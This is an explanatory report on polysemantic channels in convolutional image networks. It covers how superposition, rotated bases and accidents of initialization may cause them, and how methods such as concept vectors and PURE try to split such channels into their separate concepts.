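# Polysemantic channels in convolutional networks: how they are split, and how far channel-level diagnostics can be trusted

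## What a channel is and what it means for one to be polysemantic

A convolutional neural network classifies an image, for example as "cauliflower" or "Irish setter", by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers and outputs another stack. The first stack is the image itself, with one grid each for red, green and blue, and a classifier uses the last stack to score the possible labels. Each grid that a layer outputs is called a channel, or feature map. The numbers in it are called activations, and they are high where the image contains something the channel responds to and low or zero elsewhere.

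People who study these networks often pick a single channel and ask what makes its values rise. Some channels are monosemantic, meaning they respond to only one thing, such as curved lines, dog heads or fur. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, channel 1660 of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, activates strongly for both digital clocks and cauliflowers (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*).

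### How a layer computes a channel

A convolutional layer produces each of its channels with one filter, a small block of weights that training has set. To get the value of channel *u* at position *p*, the layer lays the filter over a small window around *p* in every channel of the previous layer, multiplies each number in the window by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. Then it moves the filter to the next position and repeats the sum with the same weights. The result is the pre-activation, *z*. A nonlinearity follows, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

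$$z_u(p) = b_u + \sum_j \sum_d W_{u,j}(d)\, q_j(p+d), \qquad a_u(p) = \max(0,\, z_u(p))$$

Here *q_j* is channel *j* of the previous layer, *d* runs over the offsets inside the filter's window, *W* holds the weights and *b* is the bias. In a 1×1 convolution the window is a single position, so the inner sum has one term. Many networks also rescale each channel between the sum and the ReLU. After training, that rescaling is a fixed multiplication and shift, so it folds into *W* and *b*.

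Weights can be positive or negative, and a person can sometimes interpret them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the weights from an early curve detector to a later one in InceptionV1, an older Google image classifier. The weights form a 5×5 grid, positive along the path of a curve and slightly negative or zero around it. Early detectors for curves of the opposite orientation have negative weights to the later detector, so they reduce its activation.

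If we group the products by the channel they came from, we get each channel's contribution:

$$c_{u,j}(p) = \sum_d W_{u,j}(d)\, q_j(p+d), \qquad z_u(p) = b_u + \sum_j c_{u,j}(p)$$

This equality is exact, and several methods for splitting a polysemantic channel depend on it. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, use it in its simplest form, for 1×1 convolutions and ordinary linear layers, where a contribution is just weight times input. An invented example shows why it is useful. Suppose a channel has a bias of −0.5 and four inputs, and we show the network a cat on a lawn and then a car:

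| Previous-layer channel | Weight | Input, cat picture | Contribution | Input, car picture | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat eyes | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shiny metal | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Grass | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum plus bias | | | 2.5 | | 2.5 |

Both pictures produce an activation of 2.5 in the channel. Nobody could tell them apart from that number alone, yet the two lists of contributions share no entries.

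The split is exact only up to the ReLU. If a pre-activation of 2 is the sum of two parts, 3 and −1, the ReLU of the total is 2, but the ReLUs of the parts are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The parts of a split channel must therefore be summed before the ReLU to reproduce the original. The bias is a smaller problem. It comes from no input channel, so any split needs a rule for dividing it among the parts.

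Researchers often compute contributions by a more general recipe, input times gradient. The gradient measures how much the later channel would change if an earlier activation changed slightly, and multiplying it by that activation gives the earlier channel's share. Hesse and colleagues add this up over all positions:

$$A_{u,j} = \sum_p q_j(p)\, \frac{\partial \sum_{p'} a_u(p')}{\partial q_j(p)}$$

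Between neighbouring layers, the gradient equals the weight where the ReLU lets the signal through and zero elsewhere, so the calculation gives the total contribution of channel *j* over the positions where channel *u* is active. Across many layers, the result is harder to interpret because the gradient also depends on which intermediate units are active for that image, and the intermediate biases are not counted. Other attribution methods handle these complications differently, and Hesse and colleagues note that their approach could use one of them instead.

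### One concept or several

Much of the literature uses "neuron" to mean a channel. Strictly, a neuron is a channel's value at one position. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the wider term "unit" for any part of a network that can have its own meaning and gives one number per input. A direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's channels, also counts as a unit.

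A channel outputs a grid of numbers, so researchers have to decide how to summarize it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, take the maximum over positions. Hesse and colleagues take the sum. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, instead treat every position in every image as a separate case. The choice can change which images appear to activate the channel most, because a faint texture that fills the image can outrank a single strong patch by sum but not by maximum.

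In this report, a concept is a kind of image content that a person can recognise and name, such as "dog face" or "vertical stripes". *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns input patterns to the same concept when they affect a neuron in the same way. On a loose reading of that definition, clocks and cauliflowers form one concept, because both raise the activation of channel 1660, and no channel could ever be polysemantic. The 2025 paper on channel 1660 acknowledges in a footnote that whatever information a channel encodes could also count as a concept. Whether a channel is polysemantic therefore depends partly on human categories, since the term means that the channel groups together things that people consider different.

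Even when the categories are settled, a unit must meet two requirements to be monosemantic. Bağcı and colleagues require that the images that strongly activate the unit belong together, and that images of the concept activate the unit. A channel that responds to a few unusual terriers and no other dogs meets the first requirement for a "dog" channel but not the second.

The best-known early example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) generated images that strongly activate this unit, while pushing the images to differ from one another. The results showed cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars as what the unit responds to. They argued that it does not detect a subtle property common to all three, because the generated images show whiskers and eyes,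 furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

They also found a place where the mixing seems to happen. A unit in the layer mixed4c detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs, and has no equally clean car detector. They called this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemanticity, but units can be polysemantic without it, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

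The practical worry was that polysemantic units make the connections between units hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations, too many to examine individually. This early work rests on close study of individual units, mostly in one network, and presents its broader claims as speculative. It shows convincingly that polysemantic units exist, but not how common they are. Estimating that requires telling them apart from two kinds of unit that look much the same.

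### Broad concepts and nameless ones

A channel may respond to varied images because its concept is broad. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit that responds to many kinds of ball. Another unit seems at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied generated images suggest that it responds mainly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activate it shows a spoon of similar colour and texture. A channel for fur would matter to dozens of dog breeds. This complicates the approach of Hesse and colleagues, who search for polysemantic channels among those that matter to two or more classes. Such a channel may respond to something the classes share, such as the fur of two dog breeds, or to a different thing in each class, and the number of classes doesn't show which is the case.

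Their solution is to look one layer back. If two classes reach the channel through the same earlier channels, they probably share a concept. If they reach it through different ones, as in the table above, they probably don't. This test is sensible but can fail, as it might for a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads in any pose. Over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each inhibiting the other, and then joins them in this unit. Because the two kinds of head reach the unit by different routes, a method that sorted single images by their contributions could well split it in two, even though most people would say it detects one thing.

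Whether a channel is polysemantic sometimes has no clear answer, because it depends on how finely the observer divides concepts. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) describes a unit that also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion, although the nine images that activate it most strongly all show human faces. An observer could count these as one concept, "face", or as two.

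A channel can also look polysemantic when it responds to a single concept for which the observer has no word. Early layers of InceptionV1 contain units that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth, blurry content on the other. These units confused Olah and colleagues at first, but the explanation seemed simple once they had it. An object in focus against an out-of-focus background produces this pattern along its edge, so the units help to find boundaries. Before anyone had the phrase "high-low frequency detector", the images that activate such a unit would have looked unrelated.

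The cat-and-car unit might also be responding to a single shared property, such as sleekness. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes a way to check. If the unit responds to sleekness, other sleek things like snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the site, researchers have run experiments of this kind on similar units and found that only cats and cars work. This is decent evidence against sleekness but weaker evidence against shared properties in general, because the test can only reject properties that somebody has thought of. The case for real polysemanticity is stronger when several proposed properties have failed the test and the contributions differ as well.

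### The usual instruments

Nearly every study of a channel starts with its top-activating images, which are the images in a collection that activate it most strongly. Gupta and Kumar take the 50 strongest positions for each channel and crop the part of the image that can influence each position. In late layers that part can be most of the image, so the crop may include much that doesn't affect the channel.

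Top images leave out other information about a unit. Yosinski and colleagues mention a unit that responds to flowers although none of its nine strongest images contains any. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires for the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both describe all of its top images, and only the pictures that don't activate the unit show that "animal" is too broad. Top images also reveal little about what lowers a channel's activation. In *What is Missing?*, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image reduces the unit's activation, which a negative weight can cause. For example, an "Irish setter" output may rise partly because the snouts of other breeds are missing. Those snouts will rarely appear in the top images, and attribution computed on those images can't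 reveal their effect either.

To judge whether the top images belong together without asking a person each time, researchers often use CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures to place images and matching texts close together in one space. The version that Gupta and Kumar use turns each crop into 512 numbers, called its embedding. Dreyer and colleagues measure how different two crops are by the distance between their embeddings. If a channel's crops fall into two tight groups far apart, the channel is a candidate for polysemanticity. Among the ResNet-50 channels they examined, the crops for channel 1929 separate into lipstick and boars, while channel 1498 responds fairly uniformly to lines and channel 712 to coral-like structure. A weakness of this method is that it relies on a second neural network to measure similarity. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed CLIP's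 similarity judgments match those of humans, and they call for checks with people.

Ablation measures a channel's effect on the network's output, while the other methods describe the channel's input. The experimenter sets the channel to zero, or to its average activation, and measures how the output changes.

### Three questions about a channel

Researchers use these instruments to ask three different questions: what activates the channel, whether that is one thing or several, and whether the network needs the channel to get its answers right. Researchers easily shift from one question to another within a paper, but the answer to any one of them doesn't determine the answers to the others.

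Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations, which describe how images determine a unit's activation, from output-based explanations, which describe how the unit's activation changes the network's output. They treat these as separate problems that may need separate methods. What activates a channel, and whether that is one thing or several, are questions about input, while whether the network needs the channel is a question about output.

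Even on the input side, a channel's label can mislead. Network Dissection, an early method for labelling channels, compares where a channel is active with hand-drawn outlines of known objects and materials, and uses the best match as the label. Gupta and Kumar object that it was not designed for channels that match several concepts. A channel that responds to both cats and cars could be labelled just "cat". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that tests whether a proposed concept activates the neuron, on the grounds that some neurons are redundant or suggest misleading concepts. The label "cat" would pass this test despite being incomplete, because pictures of cats do activate the channel.

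A channel that responds to a single class does not necessarily matter more than one with mixed responses. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses experiments that discouraged class selectivity during training. Networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. The paper also points out that ablating a channel in a trained network only shows the effect of losing a part that the rest of the network came to depend on during training. It can't show whether the network would have done just as well had it never developed such a channel.

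Whether a network needs a channel also depends on which output one measures. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single unit tends to significantly reduce accuracy on a subset of classes. Overall accuracy can hide this damage. With a thousand equally common classes, a fall from 80% to 30% on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

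A channel can also respond to something that the network doesn't fully use in its final answer. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) measures this in a ResNet-18 that classifies pets. The study divides the last 512 channels into those with positive and those with negative weights for the predicted class, then edits parts of 444 test images. When the edits changed the animal, the two groups' effects on the class score reinforced each other slightly, with a ratio of 1.089 (above 1 means reinforcement). When the edits changed the background, the effects partly cancelled, with a ratio of 0.906. The cancellation is modest, but it means that a channel's strong response to grass, for example, may indicate what the channel encodes and still overstate how much grass matters to the answer.

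## How small networks come to store several features in one unit

Nobody knows in advance which features a trained image network stores, so it is hard to work out why two of them share a channel. Researchers therefore also study much smaller networks, trained on artificial data whose features they chose. Most of this work starts from a model introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). This model passes a list of numbers through a layer with fewer units than the list has numbers, and is trained to reconstruct the list.

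### The toy model

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, and each of them counts as one feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the *n* features into *m* hidden units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

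Column *W_i* of *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer. To read feature *j* back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with *W_j*, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. If feature *i* is active, it changes this dot product in proportion to *W_i · W_j*. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference. It is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, but a layer with *m* units has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than *m* features must have some interference.

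Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance *I_i* for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

A feature's importance is how much it matters to the task. In a classifier that has to tell many dog breeds apart, for example, a floppy-ear detector might be one of the most important features.

The network stores the *m* most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse they are, if there is no ReLU at the output. With the ReLU, it can store more features when they are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

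The reason shows up in the loss on inputs with exactly one active feature, at strength 1:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features. The second is the loss from interference between them. Without a ReLU, any overlap adds to the second sum, but with one, negative overlap adds nothing. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, which the pentagon needs because its neighbouring directions are only 72° apart. As features become sparser, a larger share of the non-empty inputs have just one active feature, so this expression increasingly dominates the total loss.

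### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features, A, B and C, in directions of length 1 that are 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so each feature reads back as 1 in its own place and −0.5 in the other two. With no bias, this gives:

| Active features | Reading before the ReLU (A, B, C) | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
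| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly and two active features at half strength each. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the hidden layer holds the same values as for an empty input. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that no decoder could tell these two inputs apart.

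This arrangement reduces error only when the features rarely occur together, as digital clocks and cauliflowers presumably do in photographs. Suppose each of the three features is present with probability *p*, independently of the others and always at strength 1, and that all three matter equally. Exactly two are present with probability 3*p*²(1−*p*) and all three with probability *p*³, so the expected error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Storing two features cleanly and always guessing the average, *p*, for the third gives an expected error of *p*(1−*p*). The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. At *p* = 0.01 the overlapping arrangement has about 65 times less error, while at *p* = 0.5 it has more than twice as much.

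Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, each with two features and a single hidden unit. Such a network can keep either feature alone, or keep both by giving them weights of 1 and −1. The best option changes abruptly as sparsity and relative importance vary, and the trained networks broadly followed the calculated boundaries between options.

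They also trained networks on features that were not independent. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together ended up perpendicular where there was room. Where there wasn't enough room, the network sometimes merged two features that occurred together into one direction representing their average. A channel that merged ears and fur would probably look monosemantic, since most people would call it an animal detector.

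The number of features active at once therefore limits a layer more than the total number it stores. Shi and colleagues report theoretical bounds for the case where one fixed linear map must read every feature from a layer. The number of units the layer needs grows roughly with the square of the number of simultaneously active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the same regime, in which there are far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

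Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which toy-model results carry over to real networks. One difference that matters for channels is that the toy model's hidden units can go negative, so a unit can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative ones. A channel in a convolutional network can't do that after its ReLU. Clocks and cauliflowers both increase channel 1660's activation, so later layers have to use other channels to tell them apart.

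### Which features have to share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked which features get a dimension to themselves. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

In the 120° example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of units. The total can never exceed the number of units, so once a layer reaches that limit, it can give one feature more capacity only by giving others less.

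The best way to divide the limited capacity is to give each feature more until a little extra would reduce the loss by the same amount as it would for any other feature. Some features are so important that they get a full dimension before reaching that point, some matter so little that they get nothing, and the rest share dimensions.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few units. The result depends on the features' kurtosis, *k*, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. If *k* is 3 or less, no features share. Above 3, a feature of importance *v* shares when

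$$\frac{2}{k-1}\,\lambda < v < \lambda$$

where λ is a threshold set by the total budget. For instance, a feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a positive or negative value of fixed size has a kurtosis of 20. Features like this share if their importance lies between about a tenth of λ and λ.

Capacity allocation is a more detailed account of superposition. It predicts that the concepts most important to a classifier have channels of their own, while mixed channels hold concepts of middling importance. The derivation assumes that features are independent and that the network reaches the best solution, neither of which is guaranteed in an image classifier.

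### Polysemantic units without superposition

Units can also be polysemantic without a shortage of dimensions, because polysemanticity depends on how feature directions line up with the units, while superposition depends only on the directions themselves. In the toy model, multiplying *W* by any rotation leaves *W*ᵀ*W*, and therefore every output, unchanged. Any other set of perpendicular axes could replace the individual hidden units. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis, and that nobody should expect its units to have clean meanings.

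The ReLU acts on each convolutional channel separately. This gives the channels a privileged basis, so training somewhat favors lining features up with single channels. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this causally with activation functions that single out directions other than the individual units. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), compared activation functions with different symmetries and also attributed such clustering to the function itself.

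An incentive for features to align with units doesn't guarantee that they will, however. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two units represent two features along perpendicular directions, each 45° from the units' axes. Feature A produces values of about (0.7, 0.7) and feature B about (−0.7, 0.7). The second unit's activation rises for both features, so the unit is polysemantic. Yet there are as many units as features, the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes back gives two units that each respond to one feature.

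Lawrence Chan makes the general case in the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, where he describes three possibilities. The first is a rotated basis. He argues that this is more likely when features are sparse, because misalignment causes errors only when both features are present, so the incentive to avoid it is small and may be lost in the noise of training. The second is that a network doesn't represent features as directions at all. Chan cites an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), in which scaling up the activations of one InceptionV1 layer changed what later layers represented. If features were purely directions, scaling should change only their strength. The third is that a network might memorize its data in a code with no meaningful features, which Chan considers possible in principle but unlikely in practice.

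He also describes a network that multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*, by approximating (*x*+*y*)²/4 and (*x*−*y*)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. A researcher who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would find units that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. Whether the units are polysemantic depends on whether *x* or *x*+*y* counts as the natural feature.

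Chan does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real network, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe. He also doubts that a rotated basis explains the most striking cases, where a unit's concepts are unrelated. Still, his argument establishes that a polysemantic channel is not in itself evidence of a shortage of dimensions.

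### Mixing by accident

Even a network with plenty of units and a privileged basis can end up with units that each represent several features, because of chance in its initial weights. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a post by Lecomte and colleagues, names this effect and describes the mechanism. The weights are random before training, so some unit happens to correlate most with each feature. If something in training also favours sparse activations, that unit's lead grows until it is the only one representing the feature. Occasionally the same unit starts with the strongest correlation for two features and ends up representing both.

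Their model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues but adds L1 regularization, a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero. With *n* features and *m* units, two features have the same leading unit with probability 1/*m*. If their weights on that unit have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of the weights shrinks away. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the output ReLU keeps the features apart and both weights stay. This predicts roughly *n*²/4*m* polysemantic units. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units agreed well with the formula, which gives about 64 polysemantic units at the smallest width and 4 at the largest.

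The artificial set-up favours the result because only one feature was ever active at a time, so sharing a unit carried no penalty. One commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also noted that networks seldom use this kind of regularization. The later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, presents noise in the units' activations as a second way to get the same effect.

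Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found related behaviour without the penalty, in a network whose hidden units have a ReLU, as real channels do. The network had to recover 512 features from 64 numbers using 1,024 hidden units, with about eight features active at a time. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units, so on this task good performance did not depend on mixed units. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each. Starting the biases near −1 reliably steered training towards such solutions. Even the most monosemantic networks still had a small group of units that responded to most features at once.

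### What each cause predicts for an image network

If these explanations are right, they should leave different traces in a real convolutional network:

| Cause | Effect of a wider layer | Concepts that share a channel | Effect of a new random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Mixing falls as room for the features grows | Rarely occur together, and are not the most important | Similar kinds of pairing |
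| Rotated basis | No direct effect | No particular pattern | Different mixtures |
| Accident of initialization | Mixing falls slowly, and ends only near *n*² units | Rarely occur together | Different pairs |

Researchers have tested width most often, with mixed results. *Network Dissection* (2017) tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 256 to 768 channels. Accuracy barely changed, but many more channels matched a labelled concept, and the number of different concepts also rose. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 channels added few new concepts. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also widened every earlier layer except the first and found more concepts in those layers. We would expect these gains if a shortage of channels had kept some concepts from appearing. But the experiment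 counted concepts that matched some channel, and that count could rise without any fall in the share of mixed channels.

Two other studies don't fit the shortage account so well. *Frivolous Units* (2019) compared quarter-width with quadruple-width versions of ResNet-18, and quarter-width with normal versions of Inception-v3, using images optimized to activate single units. Width affected how interpretable the units were, but neither the thin nor the wide networks had consistently more interpretable units. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of the fully connected layer before the output. Single neurons were as interpretable as the layer's combined activity in narrow networks, but in wide networks only the combined activity was interpretable. That looks more like features spread across many units than like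 a shortage, though classifying digits is much simpler than classifying photographs.

Elhage and colleagues considered finding polysemantic units by training networks from different random seeds and looking for feature pairings that don't recur. This would work if training paired features at random, but they doubted it would because, in their own results, the pattern of co-occurrence in the data strongly influenced which features shared a unit. *Convergent Learning* (2015) had already matched units between two image networks that differed in their random initialization. Similar features appeared in both, but with different numbers of units for each. One group in the second layer had four units from one network and three from the other. The matched features are simple ones, such as diagonal edges, so they don't show whether a channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers would appear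 again in a second network.

Rare co-occurrence supports the shortage account only if the concepts in mixed channels appear together less often than pairs chosen at random. Clocks and cauliflowers rarely share a picture, as the account predicts, but the same is true of most pairs of unrelated concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to decompose a network's activations. It argues that these develop polysemantic features when two features are often active together, even if they are uncorrelated. For instance, two independent features that are each present 90% of the time coincide 81% of the time. So frequent co-occurrence may produce mixing in the autoencoder, whereas rare co-occurrence lets the network itself mix features with little interference.

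A unit can also appear to mix features when it simply responds to something they share. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examined language-model neurons that activate for both the financial and the riverside sense of "bank". Standard measures count this as two concepts compressed into one neuron, but the neuron may just respond to the word. Across models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. An image channel, like the fur unit in InceptionV1, could similarly respond to a texture that different objects share.

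Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. For a particular channel such as 1660, the evidence so far doesn't show which cause was responsible.

### Why the cause matters for the cure

Hesse and colleagues name two of these causes, a basis that doesn't line up with the channels and a shortage of channels. The two call for different remedies. In the 45° example, splitting the second unit into an A part and a B part would leave the rest of both features in the first unit, so the remedy is a new set of directions that each combine several channels. A suitable rotation can give each feature its own axis if there are no more features than channels. Otherwise the new set must have more directions than there are channels, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find such a set. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes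 that such methods can find interpretable features without superposition, so their success doesn't prove that it was present.

A channel whose concepts arrive through separate inputs, like the invented cat-and-car channel, can be repaired more locally. One could copy the channel, give each copy only the inputs for one concept, and add the results before the ReLU. This works whether a shortage or an accident brought the concepts together, as long as the earlier channels mostly keep them separate. If one earlier channel carries both concepts, dividing the inputs can't separate them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) takes the success of Dreyer and colleagues with a similar method as a sign that much polysemanticity comes from separate circuits meeting in one unit. That is reasonable for the channels that split well, but it doesn't explain why training put the concepts in the same channel.

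Overlap between features can also affect the weights that such a split relies on. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that result from this overlap. They regard these connections as a central obstacle to describing a whole network, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example. A list of contributions for one image avoids part of the problem because it includes only inputs active in that image.

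Making the layer wider may help when features share units because there are too few of them, though it takes more computation. It is less practical for preventing accidental mixtures. By the formula of Lecomte and colleagues, a layer with 256 features would need more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number of accidental mixtures below one. As an alternative that takes less computation, they suggest duplicating the mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same total, adding a little noise to the incoming weights, and training a while longer. Ideally, each copy would then drift towards one of the two features, but they report no test of this. The method also requires changing the network and training it further, which sorting a channel's images by their contributions does not.

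## Sorting a channel's strongest images by what drove them

Two methods separate a channel's meanings without changing the network's weights. Both collect the images that activate the channel most strongly and sort them into groups, in the hope that each group shows one concept. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compare how the whole layer responds to each image, while PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, compares what the previous layer contributed to the channel. Both papers appeared at workshops of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and O'Mahony and colleagues aim only for a proof of concept.

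### Grouping images by the layer's activations

O'Mahony and colleagues studied Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 130 random images per class and mostly looked at Mixed 7b, a layer near the end of the network with 2,048 channels. Averaging each channel over all positions turns an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its activation vector. For a chosen channel, the method has four steps:

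1. Take the 100 images that activate the channel most.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors. Starting with each image as its own group, keep merging the closest groups until the next merge would exceed a distance threshold. The number of groups left is the number of clusters.
3. Run k-means with that number. This algorithm places a given number of centres so that the images lie as close as possible to their nearest one. Drop the images that fit their cluster poorly, then any cluster with fewer than five images.
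4. Average the remaining activation vectors in each cluster and scale the result to length 1. This is the cluster's concept vector, a direction in the layer.

Channel 35 activates strongly for apples and for sports scenes, and a net-like pattern dominates three of its top images. With the threshold at 15, the method found all three groups, then discarded the nets because there were too few. Only 52 of the 100 images were left after this step, so the two concept vectors summarize about half of the channel's top images. Another channel responded to both peacocks and vans, and another to both toilet paper rolls and the faces of one dog breed. Channel 16, which responds to various elliptical shapes, produced a single cluster.

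The threshold controls how finely the method separates concepts. Channel 1 responds to underwater scenes. At thresholds between about 14 and 17, the method divides its images into scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral, and above 17 it keeps them together. Channel 35's images of apples and sports stay separate up to about 28. A user who wants to separate only clearly unrelated concepts could choose a threshold of 20, which would split channel 35 but not channel 1. O'Mahony and colleagues used 15, which splits both. They found some polysemanticity in most of the channels they analysed, but that finding also depends on the threshold. They suggest that concepts may vary continuously within the layer, in which case no threshold would be correct.

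To check the concept vectors, they looked at the images with the largest projections along each one, the equivalent of a channel's top images. For channel 35, these images showed apples for one vector and sports for the other. They also generated images to match each vector. The apple vector produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem, while the undivided channel produced nothing recognisable.

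Eight people, three of them experts in the field, then answered ten questions about concepts from the first eight channels. In four questions, they had to find an intruder among images of one concept, and all eight were right every time. In another four, they judged whether a label fitted a set of images, and they accepted the label 97% of the time, the one exception being an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". These results suggest that the groups are coherent, but nobody answered the same questions about the undivided channels, so the test doesn't show how much the splitting helped.

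They also report that the images in a cluster project much more strongly onto the concept vector than onto the original channel's direction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the result is close to guaranteed. The method defines a concept vector as the direction of the mean of the cluster's vectors, and for any set of vectors, that direction has the highest average projection.

A more basic problem is that a concept vector describes all the features a group of images shares, including any that had no effect on the channel. For example, the image generated for the sports vector seems to show large green squares, like football or baseball pitches. Channel 35 might respond to grass, or to the players or balls that usually appear on it.

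### Grouping images by their contributions

PURE avoids this problem by identifying which channels in the previous layer drove the activation. For each of the channel's 100 strongest images, Dreyer and colleagues use input times gradient to list how much each previous-layer channel contributed. This needs a backward pass through part of the network, which takes slightly more compute than reading off activations. K-means then sorts the lists into a number of clusters chosen in advance, usually two. Dreyer and colleagues call the centre of each cluster a virtual neuron, and they assign a new image to the virtual neuron closest to its own list of contributions.

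The PURE paper applied its method to the penultimate layer of three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-34 (512 channels), ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 (2,048 channels each). In ResNet-50, the method separated images of printed letters from images of orcas in channel 1381, and images of badgers from images of ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in channel 915.

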